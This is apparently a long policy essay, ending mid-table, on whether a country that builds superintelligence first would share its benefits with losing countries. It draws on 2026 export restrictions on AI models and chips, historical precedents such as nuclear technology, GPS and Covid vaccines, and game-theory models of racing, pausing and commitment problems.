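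Access to Mythos has been much narrower. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other American and foreign partners. Five months later, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that security teams in the American public sector could use Mythos 5.2 through a cloud service built for US government work. There was no equivalent announcement for other governments' security teams.

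OpenAI has been affected as well as Anthropic. On 26 June, it limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. In July, the CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

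A June executive order set up a voluntary system in which developers show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners for early access. The White House has kept the details secret. In August, outsiders could not say whether a foreign government might count as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed as an open question whether the rules prevent companies from sharing models with other governments.

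Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the US will end up giving different countries different versions of the same AI, much as it has sometimes kept its best weapons and sold allies slightly worse ones. So far the prediction is only partly right. Ordinary users in the US and Norway get the same version of Fable, and neither group can use Mythos. Access depends mainly on whether an organisation has been vetted. Nationality matters most in determining who gets vetted first, and in June and July Americans came first.

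### Selling AI and withholding chips

The US also tries to sell as much AI as it can. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of complete packages of American chips, data centres, models and applications, and told federal lenders to help finance them. A buyer gets working AI much sooner than it could build its own, but it then depends on American suppliers for every part, which gives Washington another way to put pressure on it.

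The United Arab Emirates is an example of a country that got a good deal from a leading state. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), it has an agreement with the US for an enormous data-centre campus, and in return it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. It has also reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, and few countries have that much money to offer. The paper cites an index in which the Emirates and Japan account for more than two-thirds of all disclosed national investment in AI independence.

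Chips have been the main thing the US withholds, and its rules have changed repeatedly:

- In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. It later added countries that might pass them on.
- In January 2025, it sorted the whole world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and everyone else, including NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, faced limits.
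- In May 2025, the Trump administration cancelled that scheme before its main rules took effect. It later let some Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip.
- On 19 November 2026, a new rule began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad instead of importing them.

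The November rule is aimed at China, but it also affects data-centre owners in third countries, who may have to turn away a Chinese customer to get their next shipment of chips. The frequent rule changes are also a burden, because a data centre takes years to plan and build. Poland, for example, went from a restricted buyer to an unrestricted one in four months without doing anything to cause the change.

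Some chips also get past the export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a growing grey market in chips and argues that any single point of control will fail. It recommended in April that the US and its partners also control access to running models, which the US did two months later without its partners.

### China's offer in practice

Xi Jinping described AI in July as something for all humanity, and Chinese companies do give away models that American companies would sell. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, about two weeks after Fable 5 became available again, and promised to publish K3's parameters by the end of the month. Open models are attractive because, as CEPA, an American think tank that studies Europe, puts it, "no country can suddenly announce a ban" on using them.

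K3 is a good substitute for most purposes but a weaker one for cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint test in which British and American government institutes had AI models attack a simulated company network. A full break-in required 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the break-in once in ten attempts, and the best American models did so six or seven times. The results slightly overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the American models, because the institutes switched off safeguards that the customer would face. Even so, a country defending itself with K3 against an attacker using a frontier model would be at a disadvantage.

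Running K3 also costs money. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips working together, so many smaller users would still rent it from a cloud company, which could cut them off. The US might also limit its use. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's secret framework doesn't restrict released open models, but that officials were still negotiating separately over limits on Chinese ones. If Washington persuaded its allies to adopt such limits, it would control their access to both their first choice of model and their fallback.

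China publishes its models while it is behind and needs users, and it might stop if it took the lead. It has already used its control of other supplies as leverage. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products containing even traces of certain Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The rules would have affected German and Korean manufacturers that had no part in China's dispute with the US. China suspended the rules a month later as part of a truce with Trump.

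### What dependence means

The US and China have about 90% of the computing power used to build and run frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the June order turned other countries' dependence from a theoretical risk into a demonstrated one. Three things make it worse than relying on a foreign supplier for, say, tractors:

- Speed: the order took effect within hours, while a government needs months or years to buy a replacement.
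- Selective treatment: the leader can restore access to some countries and not others, which lets it ask for something in return.
- Attackers keep their tools: criminals can use open models with the safeguards removed, or open accounts under false names, while law-abiding hospitals and power companies lose access.

Woodward and Rogoyski don't think most countries can solve this by building their own frontier models. The cost of training one has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020 and may pass a billion dollars by 2027. Even Britain, which has excellent researchers, is far behind. Its leading AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much.

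Smaller countries can afford a reserve. For tens or low hundreds of millions of dollars, a government could buy enough computers to run a good open model for its ministries, hospitals and power grid. Woodward and Rogoyski advise it to keep its own copy of the model, regularly test switching to it, and use suppliers from more than one country. If the government then lost access to American AI, its services would get worse but keep running. Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate guarantees of access.

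This is sensible advice for a country facing another episode like June's. It would help much less against a decisive winner, whose AI would soon far outperform a stored model. Even with today's AI, Woodward and Rogoyski call older capability "a floor, not parity". They also admit that they are generalising from one episode, which might prove to be an aberration. But the US has kept the legal power it used, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate.

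### Nuclear energy

Aschenbrenner cites nuclear technology as the precedent for his deal with the losers, but the US was less generous with it than he implies. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to keep cooperating after the war. In 1946, when only the US had the bomb, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which ended the exchange of nuclear secrets with every country, including Britain. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The US resumed close cooperation in 1958, after Britain had shown it could develop these weapons alone.

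President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, more than four years after the first Soviet test. The US then supplied research reactors, uranium fuel and training to dozens of countries, which promised not to use them for weapons and accepted inspections. The US wanted to win friends and customers before the Soviet Union did. Soviet leaders soon offered reactors to their own allies, including China.

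The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, made this a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. In return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to help them with it and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done well at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today only nine do. The nuclear powers were slower to keep their own promise to work toward disarmament, and the other signatories had no way to make them move faster. The world's stockpile grew from under 40,000 warheads in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986, before falling to roughly 12,000.

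The nuclear powers offered other countries a bargain because countries such as Sweden, West Germany and Japan could have built a bomb and could agree not to. A country that could not build superintelligence would have no similar option to give up. India's 1974 bomb test may also make the winner cautious. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water, and suppliers tightened their rules after the test. Capable AI would be at least as easy to turn to other uses, so a cautious winner might share less than Eisenhower did.

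### Satellite navigation

The American military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) to guide its own ships, aircraft and missiles. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people, and President Reagan promised that civilian aircraft everywhere could use GPS free of charge once it was ready. The full system began operating in 1995. Until May 2000, the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so a receiver's position might be off by 100 metres. When President Clinton ended this practice, the error fell to between 10 and 20 metres.

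GPS is the best precedent for hoping that a winner will share, because foreigners have gained enormously from it and paid nothing. But it was unusually cheap to share, since the satellites broadcast to everyone below them and a billion extra users cost the US nothing. By 2000 the US also had less reason to keep blurring the civilian signal, because ground stations were broadcasting corrections and the military had learned to jam the signal locally. An AI model, by contrast, uses chips and electricity for every answer, and its owner can cut off one customer without affecting the others.

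Other countries still didn't trust the arrangement. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the US could still deny the signal in a crisis, and that this possibility was enough to make others spend tens of billions of dollars on alternatives. Russia rebuilt its GLONASS system, the EU's Galileo began service in 2016, and China completed BeiDou in 2020. Most new phones can use several of these systems at once, so distrust has made the service more reliable for everyone. Europe could afford to build Galileo while it continued to use GPS, but catching up with a superintelligence would be much harder, and the winner might not allow it.

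### Covid-19 vaccines

When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, rich countries got them first. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020. By 18 January 2021, according to the head of the World Health Organization, 49 richer countries had given more than 39 million doses, while one of the poorest countries had given 25 doses in total. Rich countries had ordered early and paid well, and some had bought enough to vaccinate their people several times over.

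COVAX, an international scheme, aimed to deliver two billion Covid vaccine doses by the end of 2021, free to the poorest countries. It didn't deliver its billionth until mid-January 2022, partly because India, whose factories were supposed to be its main suppliers, largely stopped exporting vaccines in spring 2021 when infections surged at home. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had had at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

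Poorer countries still benefited greatly. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccines prevented about 19.8 million deaths in their first year, including 7.4 million in poorer countries eligible for COVAX's help. They also estimated that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if COVAX had met its target of vaccinating a fifth of the people there. The delay was shorter than for most inventions, but a great many people died during it.

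Rich countries shared Covid-19 vaccines more generously once they had more than they wanted. The US eventually donated more than 600 million doses. China, which had few infections in 2021, sent over a billion abroad that year, though it sold most of them. Companies were more reluctant to share the technology for making vaccines. Moderna said it would not enforce its patents during the pandemic, but it did not teach others to make its vaccine, and scientists in South Africa spent months working out how to copy it.

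Governments were unlikely to win votes by vaccinating Kenyans before their own pensioners. If computing power is scarce after a country builds superintelligence, its citizens will also expect to get access first. Other countries might tolerate waiting a year for medical advice, but not for protection against a new biological weapon.

### Would a winner share more, or less?

None of these countries had a decisive advantage when it shared, and some of its reasons for sharing would not survive one:

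| What leaders shared | Main reasons | Would a decisive winner still have them? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors and fuel | To compete with the Soviet Union and stop others from building bombs | Hardly, since it would have no equal rival and few countries could build their own superintelligence |
| The GPS signal | Extra users cost nothing | Yes for published discoveries, less so for AI that runs on scarce chips |
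| Vaccine doses | Surplus supplies, goodwill and fear of new variants | Yes, if AI makes goods abundant or a danger could spread back to the winner |
| Public AI models in 2026 | Revenue, and competition from other developers | Less and less, as its own economy supplies more of what it needs |

A decisive winner could also be more generous than the countries in the table. The stated reason for the June order was fear of Chinese and Russian spies, and a winner that no rival could threaten would have less to fear. It could publish the formula for a cancer drug without worrying about strengthening China. If robots made the drug for almost nothing, giving it away would be easier than donating vaccines was in 2022.

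But that reasoning applies more to the products of superintelligence than to superintelligence itself. The winner would stay dominant only as long as nobody else had comparable AI, so it would have a strong reason to guard the model, as Congress guarded the bomb in 1946. Leading states have usually set similar limits on what they shared. They gave other countries reactors but not weapons, satellite signals but not control of the satellites, and vaccine doses but not always the knowledge to make them. A decisive winner would probably share medicines and some useful services, but keep the power to withdraw the services.

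This conclusion is a guess based on a few famous cases, most of them American. Of these, the US nuclear monopoly came closest to a decisive advantage, and it was also the case in which the leader shared least. That is a bad sign for non-winners, but in 1946 the US was guarding a weapon, and superintelligence could do far more good than an atomic bomb if shared with other countries.

The June order lasted only 18 days partly because it hurt Americans too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from large American companies, asked Lutnick to lift it, and one American customer with staff in Canada sued. Many of them had lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. If another order comes, Anthropic may be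 able to cut off only foreigners, which would give American customers much less reason to object.

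## How do losers' expectations change the race?

A country that expects the winner to shut it out has more reason to take risks to win. In June, foreigners lost access to two American models within hours. A government that saw this might decide it needed its own frontier model, even if building one quickly meant skipping safety tests. Losers' expectations could therefore affect whether anyone gets through the race safely.

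Game theory offers a way to check this reasoning. Theorists list each player's choices and give each player a payoff for every outcome, a number for how good it is for that player. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. When a concert audience stands, nobody sees better than if everyone had stayed seated, but anyone who sits down alone sees nothing.

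### Trading safety for speed

The first such model of an AI race came from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.8 has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The payoffs are:

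- 1 for a team that builds AI safely
- 0 for every team if there is a disaster
- 1 − e for a team if a rival builds AI safely

The letter e stands for "enmity". When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for the team as a disaster. Despite the name, a team with no ill feeling would also have a high e if it expected the winner to treat it badly.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, its rival can overtake by going just below 0.6. Overtaking would give the rival a payoff of about 0.6, while letting the leader win would give it 0.9 × (1 − e), where e is its enmity toward the leader. With an enmity of 1, letting the leader win is worth nothing to the rival, so it overtakes. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, because the rival would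 then have to abandon safety completely to win, but this cut raises the chance of disaster to 70%.

With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can stop at a safety level of 0.6. The rival would get 0.3 either by overtaking or by letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or lower, the leader can be completely safe. The leader's attitude to safety is the same in all three cases, but it takes fewer risks when enmity is lower because its rival has less to fear from losing.

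Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They sum this up as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." A different model, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, also supports reducing enmity, because a country that is behind and only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

### Is it safer to know how far ahead a rival is?

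Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. They give each team a random capability between 0 and some maximum. When the maximum is higher, teams tend to differ more in skill and gain less by cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
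|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest when teams don't know even their own capability, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. When teams know everyone's capability, the danger comes from close races. When each team knows only its own, the danger comes from weak teams, which take big risks but seldom win if skill matters a lot. Less enmity between teams reduces the danger whenever there is any.

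These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model, letting countries see each other's capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only if a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise openness is safer, because countries that are far apart in capability find this out and compete less hard.

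Secrecy can also lead a country to race against a rival that is much weaker than it believes. In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The US hurried to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that when the US discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the US had more than 1,000.

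Countries also need information to keep a deal. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time in response to each other. They race if the risk of disaster is low. If it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing at full speed is not. At intermediate risk, either can happen. Restraint is harder when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a cheat can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Two countries that can't see each other's progress will struggle to slow down together, although knowing that a rival is close may also tempt a country to cut corners.

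### Race or pause?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption, since human extinction could be far worse than defeat. They model a frontrunner and a laggard using four quantities:

- Winner's advantage (W) is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely. A safe win pays 1 and a safe loss pays 1 − W, so W does the same job as enmity.
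- The cost of catastrophe (C) is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be. Both countries get −C, so a C of 5 means that catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead.
- Uncertainty covers how hard superintelligence is to build and whether anyone can build it at all. In the formulas it works like luck, giving the laggard a better chance.

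Each country either pauses, with a safety level of 1, or races, with a safety level of 0.85. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If every country pauses, one of them still builds superintelligence eventually, but safely.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations:

- In Safe Harmony, both countries pause because catastrophe would cost too much to risk.
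- In Preemption, both race because each fears a rival's victory more than it fears catastrophe.
- In Trust, each would pause if it were sure the other would, but would race if it expected the other to race. Both outcomes are stable.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

When the countries are equally capable and uncertainty is low, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these ranges:

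| Situation | Losers get nothing (W = 1) | Losers get 0.3 (W = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | C below 1.6 | C below 0.8 |
| Trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 |
| Safe Harmony | C above 8.9 | C above 5.9 |

If catastrophe is 1.2 times as bad as a safe win is good, two countries that expect nothing from losing will both race. If each instead expects losing to be worth 30% as much as a safe win, both can pause, provided they trust each other. If catastrophe is seven times as bad as a safe win is good, the same increase in what they expect from losing lets them pause without trusting each other.

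Subversion arises when one country is ahead. Suppose the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both countries pause. If the laggard races alone, its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. With a C of 3 and nothing for the loser, the laggard's average payoff is 0.12 from pausing and 0.15 from racing, so it races. If the loser gets 0.3, the laggard's average payoff is 0.38 from pausing and 0.34 from racing, so it pauses. The frontrunner pauses in both cases. Promising the laggard 30% of the value of winning therefore removes a 6% chance of catastrophe.

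Uncertainty about the technology can matter even more. When the countries are equal and losers get nothing, doubling it lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 2.2, because racing then improves a country's chances less. But governments have more control over how they treat losers than over how uncertain the technology is.

### When is it better to let a rival win?

A simpler case leaves out luck altogether. Suppose a country can either let its rival win safely or race and be certain of winning with a safety level of 0.85. Letting the rival win pays 1 − W. Racing pays 0.85 × 1 for the chance of a safe win, minus 0.15 × C for the chance of catastrophe. Letting the rival win is therefore better when:

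C > (W − 0.15) / 0.15

If losers get nothing, a country should let its rival win only if it thinks catastrophe is more than 5.67 times as bad as a safe win is good. If losers get 30% of the value of a safe win, that threshold falls to 3.67. A country that thought catastrophe was five times as bad would therefore race in the first case and let its rival win in the second.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed 15% risk of disaster, which Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers. In one set of survey data, between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance of such a disaster at 10% or more. Politicians may put the risk much lower. The two thresholds are 19 and 13 for a leader who thinks the risk is 5%, and 99 and 69 for one who thinks it is 1%. A leader who sees no danger will race unless losing is as good as winning. Promises to losers therefore work best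 on governments that already take loss of control seriously.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, but will race if it doubts the other will hold back. People often call the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. A deal in a prisoner's dilemma needs a way to punish cheats, while the two sides in a trust dilemma mainly need a way to check on each other.

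How the winner treats the loser can decide which game the countries are playing. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), the first country to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either country speeds up at the expense of safety, both pay a cost, c. A cautious country facing a hasty one has a chance x of coming first, which is less than half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if:

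(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose that winning is worth 100, the shared cost is 15, and a cautious country has a 30% chance of beating a hasty one. If the loser gets nothing, the expected gain from breaking a deal to go slowly is 0.2 × 100, or 20. This exceeds the shared cost, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loser gets 40, the gain falls to 0.2 × 60, or 12, and the countries are in a trust dilemma. AGI is as dangerous as before, but neither country now benefits from breaking the deal. Both could still race if each expected the other to.

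The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* agrees that the countries may be in a stag hunt but argues that this doesn't depend on the loser's payoff. In its model, nobody builds superintelligence during a pause, so a country deciding whether to break the pause compares the gamble of building it with a world in which nobody has won or lost. That comparison depends only on the value of winning, the badness of doom and the chance of doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of doom exceeds 10%.

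This objection is fair, and it applies to any agreement not to build superintelligence at all. But even in that model, the loser's payoff affects how much the countries have to trust each other. Suppose that winning is worth 1, doom −9 and a lasting pause 0, and that any attempt to build superintelligence has a 20% chance of ending in doom. If losing is worth −1, a country should pause only if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is worth 0.5, it needs to be only 17% sure, because it would be much less badly off if its rival broke the agreement.

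### Companies and people in a race

Companies also race for a prize. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies moving from AI that can automate engineering to AI that outdoes the best human experts in every field. Each company keeps some value if there is no catastrophe, and one also wins a large commercial prize. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the prize.

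| What governs the companies' speed | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A race for the prize | 18 months | 75% |
| A prize that doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule set for their joint benefit | 69 months | 6% |

In the second case, each company has an equal chance of winning the prize, regardless of when it arrives. Dividing the prize equally would have the same effect in the model, because each company cares only about its average payoff. Sharing the winnings would therefore provide most of the safety of a common speed limit without imposing one.

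The result is less striking than it looks because the method guaranteed that the contest would seem important. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario, then makes the contest just strong enough to explain companies racing at that speed. The effect of removing the contest also depends on the order of the steps. If each company first has to count all the harm its own research might do, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap between racing and the common rule.

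Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan doesn't expect it to slow them down, since each company would still gain as much from going faster as it did before.

Some evidence also comes from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired more than 300 people in a game. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

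Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people played unsafely, and neither did their general attitude to risk. They were much more likely to play unsafely if their opponent had just done so, and more likely when they were behind than when they were ahead. The researchers had not planned to test these patterns, and the effect of being behind was statistically weak. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a runaway AI would hit everyone. The experiment suggests that fear of falling behind makes people reckless, but the researchers didn't vary the loser's prize, so it isn't evidence that a better one would make people play more safely.

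### Whose expectations count?

Most of these models have only two players, both able to race. Kenya's expectations about what the winner will share don't affect the race in these models, because Kenya can't threaten to build superintelligence. In the models, the United States therefore has a selfish reason to treat China well if it wins, but no such reason to treat Kenya well. Kenyans would still benefit from a safer race, but they would have no bargaining power over what happened afterward.

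The models also treat each country as a single person. But a few leaders would decide whether China raced, and they would think about their own future as well as the country's. Amodei's coalition would offer China the benefits of AI if its government gave up AI-powered repression. Many Chinese people might be glad to lose on those terms, but for the Communist Party's leaders W could still be close to 1. Aschenbrenner's promise not to interfere in China's affairs would reassure those leaders more but do less for the people they govern. American leaders have their own interests too. Roussel and colleagues point out that a president facing an election may prefer a quick success to a safer result years later.

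A promise from one side may not be enough either. Take the two equal countries for which catastrophe is 1.2 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the US promises China 0.3 but Americans expect nothing from a Chinese victory, the US will still race, and China will race in response. American promises alone might be enough if the US were well ahead and willing to pause anyway, as in the example of Subversion. When the race is close, China would have to reassure Americans too.

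Losing countries have other options, such as sabotage, that most of these models leave out. In the simplest game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, the US and China end up sabotaging each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Root finds that adding shared risks to the game, such as losing control of AI, could make cooperation possible.

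Nobody can measure W or C, so the thresholds are only illustrations. The direction of the effect is more reliable because it doesn't depend on these numbers. A country that expects to do well even if it loses has less reason to gamble on winning, so threats can backfire. When American officials say they are racing for "global dominance", they give China's leaders a reason to expect the worst from losing, and so to take more risks to avoid it.

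A more generous promise to the loser would help only if the rival believed it. This may be why *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that sharing technology during a race can sometimes work where promising money can't. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing.

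## Can the eventual winner be bound in advance to share?

Countries losing the race would have less reason to gamble if they believed the winner would share. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share after becoming far stronger than everyone it had promised.

### Why a strong country's promise is hard to believe

Binding the eventual winner to share is an example of what Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) calls a commitment problem. Two sides may both prefer a bargain to a fight and understand each other perfectly, yet fail to agree because one of them will later gain by breaking the bargain. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. People who deal with each other repeatedly can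 often cooperate because a victim can punish a cheat next time, but a gunslinger who is cheated is killed and has no chance to retaliate.

Countries face the same problem when one is growing stronger. In a simplified version of Fearon's model, two countries are dividing ten years of income. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of taking all of it. By next year, one of them will be strong enough to take everything without a fight. It can offer its rival at most all of this year's income now, because it can't bind itself to share later. The rival expects one year's income from peace and five from war, so it will attack if fighting would cost it less than four years' income. Splitting the income equally for ten years would leave both better off than war, but the rising country would break that agreement after the first year.

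A nuclear war would cost far more than that, but secretly sabotaging a data centre might not.

Powell (2006) found the same mechanism in bargaining over anything that affects future power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938. Chips and data centres also affect future power, because a country that gives them up has less to bargain with next time.

Governments usually keep inconvenient promises because others could retaliate, stop trading with them or refuse to make new agreements. A decisive winner could ignore these threats. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives a country that develops superintelligence alone a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and points out that other countries could not then hold it to its earlier treaties. Its only remaining reasons to keep them would be domestic, such as its leaders' consciences or pressure from its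 voters and courts.

### Would China believe an American offer?

Under the deal Aschenbrenner proposes, the US would leave China alone and share peaceful benefits if China accepted limits on its own AI. China would first give up its chance of catching up, then depend on American restraint indefinitely. Ukraine made a similar trade in 1994, when it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons left on its territory in return for promises from Russia, the US and Britain to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Ukraine had never had full control of the weapons, so it gave up less than China would.

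In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways the US could more credibly promise not to destroy its rivals. One difficulty is that superintelligence could make any penalty for breaking the promise trivial. Suppose the US deposited $1 trillion abroad and agreed to lose it if it broke its word. That sum is about 3% of annual American output today, but would be about 0.5% if the economy grew by 20% a year for ten years.

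Another difficulty is that intentions change, even under the same president. A president who sincerely promised to share might come to like the idea of dominance once it was within reach.

Making sacrifices in advance does little to show a US president's intentions, because an aggressive president would make them too. Patell and Guest argue that a president who secretly planned to crush China would gain even more than a sincere one from avoiding a Chinese attack in the meantime. A public promise is slightly better because breaking it would damage the country's reputation, but American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to China.

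Patell and Guest suggest combining several weak measures. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike and close the loopholes that let presidents delay reporting covert operations. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint. None of these would stop a determined president, but each would add delay and give more people a chance to object.

The promise doesn't have to be perfect, because China's leaders are also unsure how much danger they are in. Suppose they think there is a 40% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the US would get it if so, and a 50% chance that the US would then destroy their government. The overall risk to their government is 10%. If American reassurance halved the last figure, the risk would fall to 5%, which might be low enough to prevent an attack that China already had good reasons to avoid.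 The promise might also only need to last until China caught up.

These measures are better suited to restraining the winner than to making it share. For example, a president could keep every promise not to attack China and still send it no medicines.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the US and China should agree to share while neither knows who will win. They think both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one of them has superintelligence, it will no longer have a reason to make that deal.

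Whether they are right depends on how much a country values a larger share:

| Value of a share | A certain 20% | A 20% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with its square root | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Proportional to it | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rises with its square | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The square root is a reasonable choice for things like health and comfort, because a country's first hospital does more good than its thousandth. A government that wanted to spread an ideology as widely as possible might value each extra bit of influence equally, so it would have no reason to prefer the guarantee. A government that wanted supremacy for its own sake would prefer the gamble.

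With the square root, a country should accept any guaranteed share larger than the square of its chance of winning. If the US has an 80% chance and China 20%, the US should accept anything above 64% and China anything above 4%, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. As the US became more confident, it would demand more. At a 95% chance, it would want at least 90%, and if it were certain of winning, it would refuse to share at all.

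Overconfidence could also prevent a deal. If the US thinks it has a 90% chance of winning while China thinks the odds are even, the US will want 81% and China 25%. That adds up to 106%, more than there is to share. AI companies make this more likely when they exaggerate how close they are to winning.

A dangerous race makes agreement easier. Suppose racing carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing, and an agreement would remove that risk. Even if the value of a share is proportional to its size, a country with an 80% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe should accept 68% of the total, and its rival should accept 17%. That leaves 15% for them to divide.

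Kenya could demand nothing under this formula because it has no realistic chance of winning. Citizens of the racing countries are better placed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that nearly all Americans might now support rules to stop a small group from seizing the government, and that such rules will be harder to pass once it is clear who might benefit from breaking them.

Even if everyone welcomed a deal to share, the winning country might break it once it learned that it had won. There are several ways to make that harder.

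### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The rates work like income tax bands, but they depend on the company's profits as a share of world output:

| Profits as a share of world output | Portion of profits in this band given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
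| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
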